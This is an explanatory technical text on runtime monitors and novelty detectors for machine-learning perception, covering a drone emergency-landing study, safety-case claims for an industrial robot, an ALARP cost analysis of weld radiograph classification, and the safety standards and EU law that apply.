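*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) tested whether segmentation uncertainty could help a drone avoid unsafe landing zones. When a drone fails over a city, by default it cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road. The team's software looks for a better place to land. The 2022 study follows an earlier analysis, *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021). The monitor in that analysis rejected large areas of road that the segmentation model had missed, but it let many others through.

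The drone takes a photograph and shrinks it, because segmenting it at full resolution would take about a minute. A network labels each pixel with one of eight classes. The program then lists places with no road, building or car within a safety radius and ranks them by estimated hazard. A monitor checks the best place first and moves down the list until it accepts one. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute at its current position.

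The team tested three checks:

- The first runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around the landing zone, and rejects the zone if any unsafe pixel appears.
- The second uses softmax uncertainty. If several classes each have a probability above 0.25, it replaces the pixel's label with the narrowest group that contains them all. A pixel that could be a tree or a person becomes "safe", while one that could be a tree or a road becomes "any", which leads to rejection.
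- The third uses MC dropout with ten passes, and replaces each class probability with its mean plus three standard deviations.

The second and third checks were additions to the first, so the test does not show how well uncertainty would work alone.

The test images were 70 drone photographs taken from about 50 metres up, each used in its original form and in five altered versions. A landing zone's true hazard score was 1 if it contained anything unsafe and at most 0.5 otherwise. Safety gain is the average reduction in that score from adding the monitor. Each cell shows the result for the full-resolution check alone, followed by the result with softmax uncertainty added.

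| Images | Share of unsafe zones rejected | Share of safe zones rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.816 → 0.896 | 0.105 → 0.187 | 0.144 → 0.122 |
| Changed brightness | 0.863 → 0.930 | 0.165 → 0.251 | 0.144 → 0.164 |
| Fog | 0.657 → 0.783 | 0.200 → 0.302 | 0.099 → 0.091 |
| Motion blur | 0.941 → 0.966 | 0.505 → 0.537 | 0.026 → 0.016 |
| Shifted pixels | 0.695 → 0.808 | 0.141 → 0.254 | 0.134 → 0.053 |
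| Pixel trap (sensor fault) | 0.858 → 0.903 | 0.170 → 0.263 | 0.087 → 0.055 |

Softmax uncertainty caught more unsafe zones in all six conditions but reduced the safety gain in five. It also rejected more safe zones, which could leave the drone with a worse landing zone or only the parachute. An engineer who chose between the monitors by recall would have picked the one that made landings less safe.

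MC dropout barely changed the results but raised the checking time from about 3 seconds or less to 24–47 seconds per image. Guerin and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because the network has only two dropout layers. The largest benefit came from having a better response available. Even without a monitor, choosing a landing zone reduced the hazard score on the original images by 0.502 compared with the default parachute landing.

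The test provides little evidence about novel hazards, since the unsafe things were roads, buildings and cars, all known classes. The eighth class, "background", covers everything outside the other seven, and the program accepts it with a penalty. A pond or an electrical substation could therefore be correctly labelled "background", with no uncertainty, and still be accepted as a place to land.

### Where a detector enters a safety case

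A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with an analysis of what could cause harm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Engineers can turn this into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with its laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. No such rule works on raw camera pixels, so a requirement for camera perception has to refer to the model's inputs, internal features or outputs.

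A novelty detector supports a limited claim within this argument, namely that the robot notices when the assumptions behind its perception model no longer hold. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen, using a model that recognises traffic signs:

- A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (the conditions the system is built for) of a car made for Europe.
- A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training data may cover it poorly.
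- The model may fail to learn another sign even though the training data include it.

Leaks are a known risk at the plant, so the puddle, like the rare sign, falls within the robot's intended conditions. The safety case has to cover how the robot will respond to it.

For the imaginary plant, the main claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot flags a stated share of spills of a stated size while it still has room to stop | Staged spills that the developers have not seen, filmed with the robot's own camera | Real spills resemble the staged ones |
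| False alarms are rare enough for the robot to do its rounds | Long recordings of normal work | Lighting, equipment and cleaning routines stay similar |
| The robot reaches a safe state after an alarm | Timed trials of the whole robot | The chosen response is safe wherever the alarm occurs |

Hodge and colleagues want the evidence to come from complete, relevant, accurate and balanced data, and they want testers independent of the development team to verify the model. They judge that MC dropout and ensembles, which approximate Bayesian uncertainty, are insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time. They would accept them for verification before deployment and for systems that need only a low level of safety integrity.

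Monitoring also has to continue after approval. A detector that compares only neighbouring frames could miss dust that gathers on a lens over several months, unlike a failed lamp, which changes the images at once. Hodge and colleagues note that an alarm may require engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

Much of the research covers how to raise the alarm but not what the system should do next. According to Ferreira and colleagues, complex autonomous systems usually respond by giving control to a person or braking. Handing over control can be dangerous when there is little time to react, and so can braking on a motorway. They add that the response to a novel object should not depend on classifying it better. The robot therefore needs a way to respond safely to the puddle without identifying it.

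Requirements set only for the segmentation model can fail to cover the hazard. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) uses Mahalanobis distance to reject pixels with unusual outputs. It defines risk as one minus the overlap score on the remaining pixels, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction. Its example requirements are a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. Rejecting pixels greatly reduced risk on driving images but lowered coverage. A plant robot could meet both requirements and still walk into a puddle of solvent, because a puddle covering 1% of the image barely affects either figure. At 50% coverage, the rejected pixels could also include the whole walkway.

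*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) comes closer to a complete argument. It presents a safety assurance case for a scenario with a stopped car ahead, and evaluates its run-time monitor by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Certification would still require showing how perception errors affect the safety of the whole system, which Ferreira and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

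### Weld radiographs and acceptable risk

A safety case must also specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. In the UK, operators must reduce risks until any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a network that sorts X-ray images of welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small cavities) and lack of penetration (weld metal missing from part of the joint).

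The comparison covers three ways of inspecting welds. The first uses a human inspector, who costs £350 per image and, in this calculation, never makes a mistake. The second uses the network alone. The third is a hybrid in which an inspector checks only the welds that the network labels as cracked or lacking penetration.

The cost of a failure is uncertain, but the study's assumptions imply an average of £97,500 for an unrepaired lack of penetration. An unrepaired crack costs half as much and unrepaired porosity a tenth. The table gives the expected cost per radiograph, including repairs and failures.

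| True condition | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid method costs least for sound welds, and the inspector costs least for every kind of defect. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid method costs less overall than the inspector when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. A real inspector would sometimes miss a defect, which would make the other two methods compare more favorably.

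The results for lack of penetration show how limited testing affects the estimated risk. The network correctly classified all 60 test welds with this defect, but Di Francesco and colleagues still allow for the chance that it will miss one. Their Bayesian calculation in effect adds one imaginary result for each of the four possible labels, so the estimated probability of calling such a weld sound is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Multiplying this by £97,500 adds about £1,520 to the expected cost.

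More testing could reduce this uncertainty. For 100 radiographs of welds that lack penetration, knowing the network's reliability perfectly would be worth at most £5,107. The study would not recommend verification that cost more than that, and it treats the model's risk as ALARP at that point. British regulators normally expect an operator to keep reducing risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the study's break-even test is less demanding.

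The study includes no novelty detector, and its method cannot cover unlisted defects because it needs test results for every type of defect. Its cost figures can still help to decide whether an alarm is worth investigating. Sending an image to the inspector costs £350, and repairing a lack of penetration that would otherwise go unnoticed saves about £94,500 on average. Checking alarms would therefore pay for itself if at least one in 270 revealed such a defect. By that standard, even the earlier example with 190 false alarms for every real one would be acceptable, provided that each check cost no more than £350 and the inspectors stayed attentive.

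### Standards and law for industrial machines

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function needed no more than once a year, the probability of failure each time it is needed must be below 0.1 for level 1 and below 0.01 for level 2. By the same calculation as for the benchmark, 29 independent staged spills without a miss would support the level 1 figure with 95% confidence, and 299 would support the level 2 figure. These limits apply to the whole safety function, including the camera, computer and brakes, so the detector's own probability of failure must be lower still.

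Passing such a test would not be enough, because IEC 61508 also requires measures against design errors throughout development. A class missing from the model is a design limitation that affects every encounter with that hazard, and tests on other hazards may not reveal it. The 2010 edition has no specific method for approving learned perception. Its advice against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4 concerns a different use.

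ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second arrangement suits the plant robot well, because a gas detector with a separate, conventional shutdown system could respond to solvent vapour however the camera model labelled the puddle. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to add requirements for AI in safety functions, but it was still in draft in 2025, so a manufacturer should check its current status before relying on it.

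The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale, as most segmentation models do. The Regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that alerts a person to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. A novelty detector could contribute to that function, but the manufacturer would have to show that its alerts are reliable enough.

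ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals more directly with perception errors. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, describe its preliminary 2019 version, which classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Developers try to find unknown unsafe situations and then make them safe. Henriksson and colleagues argue that this process should lead to a requirement for an OOD detector. ISO 21448 does not cover plant robots, but their manufacturers could borrow the approach.

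An uncertainty score does not by itself count as a safety function under IEC 61508, TR 5469 or the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer who wants to rely on one has to show that the whole chain, from the camera to the robot's response, reduces risk by the required amount. Without that evidence, the score can still serve as an extra warning, but the safety case has to rely on other protection.
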